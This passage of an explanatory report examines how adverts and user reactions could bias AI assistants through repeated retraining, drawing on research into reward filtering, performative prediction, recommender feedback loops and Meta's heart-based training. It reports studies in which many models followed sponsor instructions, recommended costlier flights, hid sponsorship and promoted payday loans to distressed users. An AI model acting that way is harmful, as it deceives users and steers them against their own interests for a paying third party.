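Filtering therefore has the same effect as training on a reward, even without a reward model. When users choose among very many outputs, t rounds of filtering are equivalent to one run of reward training with β set to 1/t. Ten rounds are equivalent to a β of 0.1, the value in the software example.

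The theorem applies to anything that makes people select an output. If a discount shown beside an answer makes people more likely to keep that answer, the discount is part of r, and repeated training will optimise for the discount as well as the answer's quality.

Suppose that two accounting programs, A and B, are equally good and that an assistant recommends each of them half the time. A's maker advertises more generously. Users press thumbs-up on 11 per cent of the answers that mention A and on 10 per cent of those that mention B, and the company trains the next model on the answers with a thumbs-up. Each round multiplies the odds of A against B by 11/10:

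odds of A against B after n rounds = 1.1ⁿ

| Rounds of retraining | Answers that mention A | Answers that mention B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 62% | 38% |
| 10 | 72% | 28% |
| 20 | 87% | 13% |

Users like A no more in the tenth round than in the first. The same one-point advantage has simply applied ten times, each time to a log that already contained more of A. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

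- The company trains each model only on the kept answers of the model before it.
- Each new model reproduces the mix in its training data exactly.
- The rates stay at 11 and 10 per cent.
- No other training or testing corrects the drift.

Real companies are unlikely to meet all of these conditions. B's maker might notice falling sales and buy adverts of its own, which would shrink or reverse A's advantage. A company would also normally train on much more than liked answers.

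If users instead compared two answers side by side, with the same relative preference for A, A's share would reach only about 62 per cent after ten rounds. In many pairs, both answers would mention the same product, so the user's choice could not favour one product over the other.

Ferbach and colleagues also tested the theory on a real image generator, trained on small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, birds and ships. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, and the researchers used simulated choices to select 2,500 of them for retraining. When the choices favoured aeroplanes, the generator ended up producing almost nothing else.

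A second version of the test is closer to the problem of adverts. It favoured images that a separate program could classify with confidence. The rule did not mention any class, but the program was more confident about some classes than others, so the shares of the ten classes became increasingly uneven over repeated rounds. Thumbs-ups that partly reflect discounts could have a similar effect, even if no training rule mentions paid products. The selection in this test was much harsher than a one-point difference in ratings, so it gives little indication of how fast an assistant would drift.

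### Corrupted selection and reference data

In practice, commercial considerations would influence only some users. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) extends the theory to a mixed group of people choosing outputs, some for reasons unrelated to what ordinary users want. Wei and Zhang were concerned with sabotage, such as a company paying people to pick bad outputs on a rival's service, but the same mathematics applies to users who press thumbs-up because of a discount.

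They found that the outcome depends on the covariance between the two sets of preferences, which measures whether both tend to favour the same outputs. If they do, the model still moves towards what ordinary users want. If the preferences conflict, the model is no longer guaranteed to do so, and the quality of its outputs may fall or fluctuate. On this account, adverts for good products would do less harm than adverts for bad ones.

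The result is less reassuring for A and B. The programs are equally good, so users' genuine preferences don't favour either, and nothing counteracts the growth in A's share. Users' genuine satisfaction also stays the same, so a company that monitored only satisfaction would see no problem while B's maker lost most of its recommendations.

The usual remedy is *reference data*, a fixed set of unfiltered examples, such as answers by paid writers, that the company adds in every round. In Ferbach and colleagues' image test, a mix containing two-thirds real photographs kept the ten classes roughly even, though the reward still rose for a while before levelling off. They also proved a limit on how far the model can move from the reference data, but the proof applies only when filtered data makes up less than 1/K of the mix, where K is the number of outputs users choose among. With four outputs,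 the filtered share must be less than a quarter.

Reference data would limit A's gain over B. If half of each round's training data came from a fixed set that mentioned A and B equally often, A's share would rise to about 52 per cent and stop there. If the fixed set made up only a tenth of the data, A's share would level off at about 68 per cent.

The composition of the reference data matters as much as the amount. A company that used old conversation logs as its reference set would hold the model close to any bias already in those logs. Wei and Zhang also found that adding real data is not a sufficient defence when the corrupted preferences conflict with the genuine ones.

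*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) later relaxed another assumption by letting users' tastes drift towards whatever the model shows them. Without reference data, an item with a large enough head start takes over completely and users come to prefer it, so the winner depends on which item starts ahead. With enough reference data, the model and its users settle into the same final state wherever they start. Experiments with image generators and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, supported these results.

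If people come to trust A more as they keep seeing it recommended, its 11 per cent could rise over the rounds, and the table above would understate the drift. Wei and colleagues also summarise two related extensions. Zhao and colleagues found that reference data still stabilises training when users have different and noisy preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that even well-meant selection can backfire when several models affect one another.

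### Learning a sponsor's instruction by imitation

Sponsored text in the logs can also change a model without any user ratings. Some assistants work under a *system prompt*, a set of instructions from the company running the service that users normally do not see. A travel site might use its system prompt to tell the assistant to favour certain airlines. If engineers drop the system prompt when they later prepare the log for training, the training data will contain a traveller's question and an answer recommending a sponsored flight, but not the instruction that led to it.

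Fine-tuning on such examples makes the answer more likely after the question *alone*. The original model recommended the sponsor because of the instruction, whereas the new model does so by default. For a model that imitates its training data perfectly:

new default rate = q × (rate with the instruction) + (1 − q) × (rate without it)

The share of logged answers that the assistant wrote under the instruction is q. If q is 20 per cent, and the assistant recommends the sponsor 50 per cent of the time with the instruction and 10 per cent of the time without it, the new default rate is 18 per cent. The sponsor would get these extra recommendations even after its contract ended.

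If the engineers keep the instruction in the training examples, the model can learn the two behaviours separately and keep recommending the sponsor only 10 per cent of the time when nobody asks it to. Engineers could see removing the prompt as harmless tidying, especially if it also contains confidential details.

Engineers sometimes train a model on responses generated with a long prompt, but remove the prompt from the training data, so that the model learns to behave the same way without it. This is called *context distillation*. The same process could unintentionally build the effect of sponsored instructions into a model's weights.

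Wu and Bao proposed putting tags around sponsored material in the model's input. The tags would help engineers find the affected conversations later, but not the sponsored parts of each answer, because the model blends sponsored and other material into one text. Wu and Bao also described fine-tuning a model on hand-picked examples of well-placed adverts to make it better at including them. A company that accidentally trained on old sponsored answers would be doing much the same thing, but with examples nobody had checked.

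ChatGPT's labelled adverts should not cause this problem if OpenAI's description of its system is accurate, because the chat model writes its answers without access to the adverts. The risk is greater for shopping and travel assistants whose operators give them commercial instructions.

### How often models follow such instructions

The more often a model obeys a sponsor's instruction, the more sponsored text there will be in the logs to imitate. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often 23 models obeyed such an instruction while acting as a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt suggested favouring the sponsoring airlines but did not require it. Each model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one that cost a little over half as much.

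Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 per cent of the time, Qwen3 Next 70 per cent, GPT-5.1 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 37 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 28 per cent. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

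Wu and colleagues chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial to cancel out any bias the models had toward particular brands. A model trained on these answers would therefore learn to recommend expensive flights rather than a particular airline. On a real travel site, the same few airlines might pay for sponsorship for months, and a model trained on the log could learn to favor those airlines.

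A later model could also learn which users to steer towards sponsored flights. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64 per cent of the time to users whose messages suggested a well-paid job, compared with 49 per cent for users who seemed poorer. If a later model imitated those answers without the sponsorship instruction, it might offer worse deals by default to people who sound wealthier.

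In another experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor and asked the assistant to book it. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time. The models stated no false facts about the flights, but when they mentioned the sponsored option, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average. An engineer who cleaned the log by searching for words such as "sponsored" would miss many of those answers.

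*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten models with freely available weights and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and found the same main result. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0 per cent. Individual models ranged from 17 to 81 per cent.

The exact rates are less certain, because an AI judge decided which flight each answer recommended. On the same 1,000 replies from the open models, the sponsored rate was 47 per cent according to GPT-4o, 65 per cent according to gpt-oss-120b and 71 per cent according to GPT-4o mini. Ratings of disclosure varied even more between judges. In the booking experiment, one judge rated 5 per cent of replies as hiding the sponsorship, and another rated 33 per cent that way.

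The most alarming result in the replication concerns payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high interest. The user described being in financial distress, and the system prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders. Maier and colleagues counted a promotion in 958 of 1,000 trials with the open models and in all 200 with the OpenAI models. However, they counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would also have counted. After reading 30 replies, they put this overcount below 2 per cent, but even with no mistakes among the 30, it could plausibly be as high as 10 per cent. Wu and colleagues found a rate of 71 per cent for GPT-5.1 in their own version of this test.

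Users could largely cancel the sponsor's influence on flights with one extra sentence. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the sponsored rate fell to 1 per cent for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI models. The table may matter less than the paper's title suggests, because asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight cut the rates to 2.4 and 6.5 per cent. Few ordinary users are likely to add such a sentence, so most of a real log would still reflect the instruction.

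### How people rate answers with adverts inside them

Users' ratings may not weed out sponsored answers before training, as the study of 179 people mentioned earlier suggests. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) first released it as *GenAI Advertising* and later published it in a journal as *Ads That Talk Back*. They built a chatbot that worked relevant products into its answers, and gave people tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some participants used a version without adverts, some a version with unlabelled adverts, and some a version with a small "Sponsored" link under each answer that contained an advert. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, making six groups of about 30 people. No participant knew beforehand that the study was about advertising.

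This study included answers with no advert, unlike the comparison of advert positions by Ai and colleagues. With GPT-4o, participants rated the chatbot as more helpful and credible when its answers contained unlabelled adverts than when they contained none. Some mistook the product links for references, which made the answers look better supported. Labelling the adverts lowered the ratings, but participants still found the labelled version more helpful than the one without adverts. About half of those shown the label did not notice it.

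The answers themselves had not improved. In standard tests by Tang and colleagues, the advertising instructions cut GPT-4o mini's score from 64.6 to 62.2 per cent on a broad knowledge test and from 30.8 to 28.2 per cent on a programming test. Its scores on four other tests changed little. In a further test, GPT-4o judged the answers and gave those with adverts lower marks in every category. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, later put the overall loss at 3 to 4 per cent on many tasks.

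If real users reacted like the GPT-4o groups, filtering by thumbs-up would keep a larger share of the sponsored answers than of the others, and each round of training would make the model more likely to produce them. This inference is tentative because each group had only 30 participants, who used the chatbot for about half an hour. Once they learned about the adverts, many called them manipulative or intrusive, so a company whose users knew about the practice might see ratings fall instead.

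The quality of the model also seems to affect how people react to adverts. Participants viewed the advertised products more negatively when GPT-3.5 presented them, and one described that version as "more of a salesperson". A more capable model can fit an advert into an answer more smoothly, so poor ratings are less likely to filter it out.

### Learning from what users type next

Companies may soon need ratings less, because a newer method trains models directly on users' ordinary replies (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*). A reply such as "I said YES or NO only" shows what was wrong with the previous answer.

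Their method first has the model calculate how likely each word of the original answer was, given the conversation up to that point. The model then recalculates these probabilities with the user's next message added to its input, as a hint about what the user wanted. Training makes a word more likely in future if the hint raised its probability, and less likely if the hint lowered it. In the yes-or-no example, the hint lowers the probability of everything after "YES".

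The researchers applied this to 14,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved on all five measures, rising from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on a test of general helpfulness. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on that test, from 37.9 to 46.1 per cent, but got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and coding questions.

The method also shows that a model can learn behaviour from text that is later missing from its input. The user's next message is in the input when the model generates the better answer, but the model is then trained to give that answer without the message. A sponsor's instruction that engineers remove before training would affect the model in the same way.

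Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions, their method implicitly maximises the user's reward, so the argument about ratings applies here too. If an advert affects what people type next, the reward the model learns is quality plus a commercial term, and training cannot separate the two.

Whether training makes a model mention advertised products more or less often would depend on users' replies. In Tang and colleagues' study, 27 participants asked about advertised products, with questions such as "is ted-ed affordable". Given this question as a hint, a model would probably assign a higher probability to the mention of TED-Ed, and training would reinforce it. About 18 participants asked about the advertising itself, and many of them wanted it removed. A request such as "Remove the portion about nike, please" would have the opposite effect.

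Adverts outside the answer could have a similar effect. Suppose the designer sees the discount advertised under ChatGPT's comparison of four programs and asks about that program. The question looks like interest prompted by the answer, and the log might not show that an advert prompted it. Kleine Buening and colleagues report that irrelevant follow-up messages have little influence on the training. That would help when a user changes the subject, but the designer's question is clearly relevant to the answer, so it could still influence the training.

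The Qwen models and the two versions of Olmo 3, another open model, learned from people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If a company published or sold logs of conversations containing adverts, those adverts could therefore influence assistants whose own makers had never shown any.

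## What repeated retraining does to a small bias

In the example of accounting programs A and B, A's slight lead in thumbs-ups stayed the same in every round of retraining. In practice the lead might grow, because people may come to trust A when the assistant keeps recommending it. The old model's recommendations would then have changed the data used to train the new one.

Researchers call this effect *performativity*. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a customer more interest. The higher payments make default more likely.

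Predictions can also prevent themselves from coming true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts two kinds of hospital model. When a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. When a model predicts that a discharged patient will probably return, the hospital may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home.

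Adverts, too, could either raise A's ratings by making it more familiar or lower them if so many people take up its free trial that its support staff cannot cope. Whether a small commercial bias grows, levels off or fades depends on how strongly users react to the model and on what the company carries over from one round of training to the next.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues described retraining as a routine. A company deploys a model, collects the data that result, finds the model that fits those data best, and deploys that one. They called this *repeated risk minimisation*:

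next model = the model with the lowest average loss on D(current model)

Loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. D(current model) is the data that people generate while the current model is in use.

A *stable point* is a model that this routine leaves unchanged, because it already fits the data it gives rise to. An *optimal point* is the model with the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it gives rise to. The two can differ, as a coin example from the same paper shows. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time when nobody makes a prediction, and each 10 points of confidence in heads above 50 per cent adds 2 points to the chance of heads.

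- A model that ignores its own influence predicts 70 per cent. Once it is in use, the coin lands heads 74 per cent of the time.
- Retraining moves the prediction to 74 per cent, then 74.8, and finally 75, where prediction and outcome agree. This is the stable point.
- The optimal model, if the loss is the squared error, predicts 83 per cent, although the coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time. Its forecast is too high, but its average loss is slightly lower because the coin has become easier to predict.

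"Optimal" therefore means best for whoever wants low loss, and a company can sometimes lower its loss by making people more predictable. Neither "optimal" nor "stable" means that a model is fair or good for its users, and a stable model can still favour A.

Retraining is certain to reach a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

- ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount.
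- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model.
- β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change.

Retraining settles if people react weakly enough to each change in the model that each correction is smaller than the last. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If people react more strongly, retraining may never settle. In an extreme case, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic forecast could behave like this if every driver avoided any road with a predicted jam.

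Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal points lie close together. The guarantee weakens as people react more strongly to the model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic pointed out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that a stable model can be far from optimal.

These proofs assume a loss shaped like a single smooth bowl, which large neural networks do not have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) moved the theory closer to assistants by assuming that the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights, since users react only to what they see. Still, the condition above does not guarantee that retraining an assistant on its own logs will converge.

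### A lasting pull and a passing one

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asked what happens when a model's influence is strong. The starting assumption is that some part of the outcome does not depend on the model at all. On a video site, the outcome might be how long people watch. The quality of a video affects that, but so does the site's own prediction, because the site gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place. In the simplest version:

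outcome = s + b × (deployed prediction)

Hardt calls s the *stable signal*, and b is the strength of the feedback. The next model learns to predict this outcome, so each round replaces the old prediction with s + b × (old prediction). After many rounds the prediction is s × (1 + b + b² + …). If b lies between 0 and 1, this sum settles at

s/(1 − b)

Any error in the first model shrinks by the factor b each round, so it eventually disappears.

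Hardt concluded from this that repeated retraining will end up ranking items by quality, even if a click depends 90 per cent on where a platform displayed an item and 10 per cent on the item's quality. If b is 1 or more, the predictions can grow without limit, but engineers can prevent this by penalising large predictions or rescaling them after each round. The predictions may then be too high or too low overall but still put the items in the right order.

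Hardt's paper does not apply the theorem to commercial bias, so the application below is an extension and uses invented numbers. The theorem requires only that s does not depend on the model, so s can include things other than quality. If A's maker offers the same discount every month, s also includes the extra goodwill from the discount.

Suppose A and B are equally good and each has an s of 0.50, on a scale that can go above 1. A's adverts add a steady 0.05, and b is 0.4 for both. B settles at 0.50/0.6, or 0.833, and A at 0.55/0.6, or 0.917. The feedback widens the gap created by the adverts from 0.05 to 0.083, but the ratio of A's score to B's stays at 1.1 (0.55/0.50).

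| Rounds of retraining | Gap after A starts advertising | Gap after A later stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.082 | 0.001 |

A temporary bias fades quickly under retraining, because each round removes 60 per cent of what remains. But a steady commercial pull persists just as a real difference in quality would, so an engineer who saw A stay ahead round after round might take this as evidence that A was the better program.

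The outcome changes if the feedback is stronger for one product. Suppose b is 0.5 for A, perhaps because its free trial makes a recommendation easy to follow, and still 0.4 for B. A then settles at 0.55/0.5 = 1.10, which is 1.32 times B's score. If the adverts stop but the free trial remains, A falls only to 1.00 and stays 20 per cent ahead of an equally good rival. Hardt's result that retraining recovers the right order relies on feedback being equally strong for every item. The paper also covers feedback that varies between items, in which case the final scores need not follow the stable signal.

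In the earlier filtering example, A's share of the answers headed towards 100 per cent because the company carried over the *number* of liked answers, so A's larger share in one round became the starting point for the next. Here A's advantage stops growing because the company estimates a *score* for each product, and a thousand extra answers about A make its estimate more precise without raising it.

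A reward model also estimates scores, so it should behave more like Hardt's example. The assistant that engineers train with it can still drift further if each new version starts from the previous one, because every round of reward training then multiplies the odds in A's favour again. The odds shift only once if every version starts from the same original model.

### Narrowing in simulated recommenders

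Recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, have long learned from user behaviour that their suggestions influenced. Researchers can rarely experiment with retraining on a real platform, so most studies of this feedback loop are simulations.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users whose real tastes never changed. It compared six ways of recommending items, including one that chose at random and an ideal one given exact information about what each user would enjoy. In one set of runs, each system trained once and then made recommendations for 50 rounds. In the other, it retrained in each of 90 rounds on everything users had chosen so far.

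After a single training, users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every system except the random one kept making users' choices more alike than their tastes justified, without a matching increase in enjoyment. The users who benefited least were generally those whose choices overlapped most with their nearest neighbour's.

Chaney and colleagues also warned that judging a new recommender on records of what users chose under the old one favours systems that resemble the old one. Similarly, an assistant that recommends A as often as its predecessor did could look accurate on the predecessor's logs, so a routine check might give a biased model a good score instead of detecting the bias.

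In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. They ran three recommendation methods for 20 rounds. In each round, simulated users picked from the recommended films, favouring those near the top of the list, and the researchers added the picks to the data.

All three methods came to recommend more popular films on average. The range of films recommended across all users also shrank, most clearly for the method that started with a relatively wide range. Popularity rose because the users' picks were added to the data. If recommended films are more popular than the average film in the data, adding the picks raises that average, and the next model learns from the higher average. Each step is small when the new picks are few compared with the existing data.

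Men had supplied about three-quarters of the ratings, and women's recorded tastes moved further from their starting point than men's did. The simulation did not model any change in what people actually liked, so only the record of their tastes changed. Similarly, ChatGPT users who decline adverts leave fewer records, so a model trained on the whole log might increasingly treat them like users who see adverts.

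In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user who became more interested in an item after clicking on it and less interested after ignoring it. The system chose 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the speed of change over 30 runs. Under four of the five systems they tested, all except the one that chose at random, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

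Accurate predictions did not prevent this narrowing, which was fastest under a system that predicted perfectly which interests would grow most quickly. The best remedies were to keep showing some items at random and to keep adding new ones. These results depend on the simulation's assumption that clicking strengthens interest. Jiang and colleagues noted that studies of real users conflict on whether such narrowing occurs.

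None of these simulations included adverts. They make it plausible that retraining can enlarge a small imbalance without anyone intending it, but they give no reliable estimate of how much an assistant would drift.

### Adverts that changed unpaid recommendations

The closest real precedent comes from Taobao, one of China's largest shopping platforms. The Guess What You Like feed in its app mixes three advertising slots with hundreds of unpaid, or *organic*, recommendations. But Chen, Pan and colleagues (2019) explained in *Learning to Advertise for Organic Traffic Maximization in E-Commerce Product Feeds* that the organic recommender learns partly from how shoppers behave towards adverts. Most of them worked for Alibaba, Taobao's owner.

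The researchers followed 1,000 products whose organic traffic had been stable for three days before an advertising campaign. During the campaign, organic traffic rose for 724 of them, and for 462 it rose by more than half. After the adverts stopped, 601 products gained still more organic traffic. Another 302 lost more than 10 per cent of the organic traffic they had during the campaign, but 171 of those still had more than before the campaign.

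These figures suggest a lasting effect, but the comparison had no control group. Sellers often advertise when they launch a product, cut its price or expect demand to rise, so organic traffic might have increased even without the adverts.

A later test on the live platform gives better evidence of causation. Chen and colleagues randomly divided 1,305 products into two groups. In one group, an algorithm adjusted the advertising bids to maximise organic traffic. The other group kept the existing bidding method. Before the algorithm started, the gap in organic traffic between the groups fluctuated randomly. Three days after it started, the gap had widened significantly in favour of the first group.

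The test compared two ways of bidding, so it doesn't measure how advertising compares with no advertising. The sellers had also volunteered products with room to gain, and products in the two groups may have taken traffic from each other, which would exaggerate the difference. Yet the researchers changed only the bids for adverts, and the organic recommendations also changed.

More advertising did not always bring more organic views. In a simulation with data from the feed, setting every bid to the maximum brought 519,633 extra views through adverts but only 88,667 through organic recommendations. The algorithm, which adjusted the bid for each product each day, brought far fewer extra views through adverts, about 196,000, but about 258,000 through organic recommendations. The spread of advertising across products and days evidently mattered as well as the total.

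Alibaba put the algorithm into Taobao's advertising system instead of fixing the leak, so advertisers could deliberately use a side effect of shared training data. An AI company could be tempted to do the same if it found that adverts improved a product's standing in later models.

Taobao's experience also suggests that retraining may not always remove the effects of a temporary bias. In Chen and colleagues' account, a product needs exposure to get clicks, and clicks to get more exposure. Products that the recommender scores highly can always get organic traffic, but some others get none if they start below a certain threshold of exposure. A short advertising campaign can lift such a product over the threshold, and it may then stay there without adverts. A poor product usually falls back when the campaign ends.

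Hardt's simplest model has no such threshold, so a temporary push always fades. Where a threshold exists, the push can have permanent effects. Wei and colleagues found something similar when users' tastes drifted towards whatever a model showed them. This is not always harmful, because a campaign may help people discover a good product that wasn't being recommended, but it favours sellers who can afford campaigns.

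Amazon's search results may work similarly. For *Sponsored is the New Organic*, Dash, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) ran 4,800 searches on Amazon's sites in the United States, India, Germany and France. Nearly 30 per cent of the results were sponsored. In 85 per cent of cases, at least one sponsored result appeared above the top organic one, and in more than half, the top sponsored results cost 50 per cent more than the corresponding organic ones.

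Amazon's organic ranking uses earlier clicks and purchases. Dash and colleagues cited a complaint in which the US Federal Trade Commission said that shoppers in Amazon's own experiments were 46 times as likely to click on advertised products as on others. They warned that clicks on adverts could therefore raise a product's organic rank later, but they did not measure whether this happens.

On Taobao, clicks on adverts go directly into the data that train the organic recommender, whereas OpenAI says it runs ChatGPT's adverts on separate systems from the chat model. Unless clicks on those adverts reach the chat model's training data, any commercial bias would have to enter less directly, through ratings or through what users type after seeing an advert.

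### When a model learns from its own answers

A deployment log also contains the assistant's own answers, and a company that trains on them feeds the model its earlier output. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when this enlarges a bias. In each round, m new examples come from people and k come from the latest model, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. If a newly trained model exaggerates the bias in its training data by at most δ, the total exaggeration never exceeds

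(m + k)/m × δ

The limit is twice the exaggeration in a single round if half of the new examples come from people, and five times if only a fifth do.

How much a model exaggerates a bias in its data depends mainly on how it chooses its outputs. Suppose two-thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of photographs are nurses, one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most likely label will call everyone a nurse, while a model that *samples*, choosing each label as often as it occurs in the data, will keep the two-to-one ratio. Similarly, an assistant that learned from data with 52 per cent of recommendations for A and 48 per cent for B would keep that split if it sampled, but would recommend A every time if it always gave the more likely answer.

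Taori and Hashimoto tested this in three settings:

- **Computer-generated pictures of animals and objects.** Half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80 per cent of the new pictures, its share of "dog" labels had risen by only 0.8 points. With 50 per cent, the rise was 0.3 points.
- **Photographs of people's activities.** The researchers looked at activities for which about 70 per cent of the labels were female. The first model already chose the female label 90 per cent of the time, and after 16 rounds it did so 97 per cent of the time with the larger share of model labels and 95 per cent with the smaller. Activities with mostly male labels shifted the other way.
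- **Text by GPT-2, an early language model.** The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words. It rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with *beam search*, a method that looks for the most probable text.

Under beam search, the rise exceeded the predicted limit, which the researchers had calculated from the exaggeration in the first model alone. A company can therefore use the formula to estimate the danger, but should not treat the estimate as a guarantee.

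Reward training makes an assistant more likely to give the answers with the highest predicted ratings, so it can recommend the favoured product more often than its training data did. This can happen even if the assistant chooses every word by random sampling. Assistants usually choose their words with some randomness, which should help to keep existing proportions stable, but reward training changes the probabilities they sample from.

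Fresh human data can also remove an old bias. Hardt considered a language model retrained repeatedly on a mixture of real text and text from the previous model. If 10 per cent of the mixture is real, each round removes 10 per cent of the remaining difference between the model's output and real text, so about a tenth of the original difference is left after 22 rounds.

A bias fades much more slowly when old data is kept. If a company adds every round's data to a growing pool, the old text keeps influencing every later model. If 10 per cent of the additions are real, halving the remaining bias takes, in the long run, about a thousand times as many rounds as the company has already completed. If a company stopped showing adverts but kept training on all its old logs, the adverts might still affect its models for years.

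Both results assume that the human data are free of the bias. Thumbs-ups on answers shown beside adverts are also human data, but collecting more of them would renew the commercial bias.

### How closely an assistant resembles a recommender

The analogy is weakest in how much a company's logs shape the product. A feed like Taobao's learns mainly from users' behaviour. An assistant also learns from books, websites, code, written examples and paid raters, and most of that material has no connection with the adverts beside its answers.

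Suppose, in the worked example, that users' reactions determine only 10 per cent of the score the company trains on, and that paid raters, who see no adverts and rate A and B equally, determine the rest. The commercial pull falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and the feedback strength falls from 0.4 to 0.04. The final gap between A and B is 0.0052, about a sixteenth of the original 0.083. Mixing in other data therefore reduces the bias and removes nearly all the amplification. The protection would be weaker where paid raters supply few examples, such as on the choice between two obscure accounting programs.

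Recommenders also retrain more often than assistants. Taobao's recommender learns from several days of behaviour at a time, while months may pass between an assistant's major versions. Fewer rounds give a bias less chance to build up, but in the worked example the gap reached 0.070 of its eventual 0.083 after only two rounds, so infrequent training would not prevent most of the effect. It would also slow the recovery after the adverts stopped, because the bias fades only with further rounds of training.

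Retraining from a base model that has not yet learned from users' ratings removes any bias in the previous assistant's weights, but not bias in the training data. Taori and Hashimoto reset GPT-2 to its original weights before every round, and its writing still became more repetitive under beam search because the training data had changed. Starting from the base model would help an AI company most if it also discarded or corrected its old logs.

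For shopping questions, an assistant does much the same job as a recommender with very few slots. Someone who asks for accounting software wants the names of real products, and a useful answer may mention only three or four. This limits an advantage that assistants have in principle, which is that they write new text instead of ranking items from a list, so they have endless ways to answer and are less likely to narrow. The value of b will also depend on whether people follow an assistant's suggestions more readily than a ranked list, and this may differ between a cheap phone case and an expensive program.

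None of the work described here measured b for a deployed assistant. A company could try to estimate it with a method from Hardt's paper, which needs only the predictions of three successive models. Feedback makes the change in predictions between the second and third models b times the change between the first and second. In the worked example, A's score rises by 0.05 after the first round of retraining with adverts and by 0.02 after the second, and 0.02/0.05 gives the correct value of 0.4.

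The method works only if everything outside the model stays the same. OpenAI's advertising has expanded so quickly that changes in the adverts could easily look like feedback. Even a perfect estimate would give only the total stable signal for each product, 0.55 for A and 0.50 for B. To attribute A's extra 0.05 to advertising, the company would have to compare users who saw the adverts with similar users who did not.

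## What happened when assistants were trained on user reactions

Several companies have described what their assistants learned from users' reactions. Meta trained chatbots on hearts and thumbs-ups, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to GPT-4o's training, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor used programmers' responses to retrain its model several times a day. The second premise, that companies train later models on their deployment logs, therefore holds for at least these products.

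None of these companies tested for commercial bias by measuring whether a model came to favour particular products or advertisers. The researchers who ran related simulations didn't measure this either, although the *Moloch's Bargain* experiment rewarded models for simulated sales.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to put a heart on it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), who all worked at Meta, trained versions of the chatbot to earn more hearts. Only about one answer in a thousand received a heart, so the researchers collected a million examples, raising the share of answers with hearts to 10 per cent. They used these examples to train a reward model that predicted whether a user would give an answer a heart.

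The researchers then trained three versions of a large Llama 3 model. Each version learned from a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on expert raters' judgements. The versions differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. In a live test, randomly assigned users sent each version at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers with "bye" |
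|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Heart reactions rose from about 1,000 per million answers to about 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. Chance typically moves such a difference by about 46, so the larger gain is clearly more than chance, while the smaller one could be between 1 and 19 per cent. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

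The helpfulness score, which is the average output of a reward model, fell by about 4 per cent in the moderate version and 16 per cent in the aggressive one. Because the score has no natural unit, these figures show the direction of the change better than its importance. Safety violations, measured separately, rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions. One likely reason is that users seldom react to a refusal with a heart, even when refusing is right.

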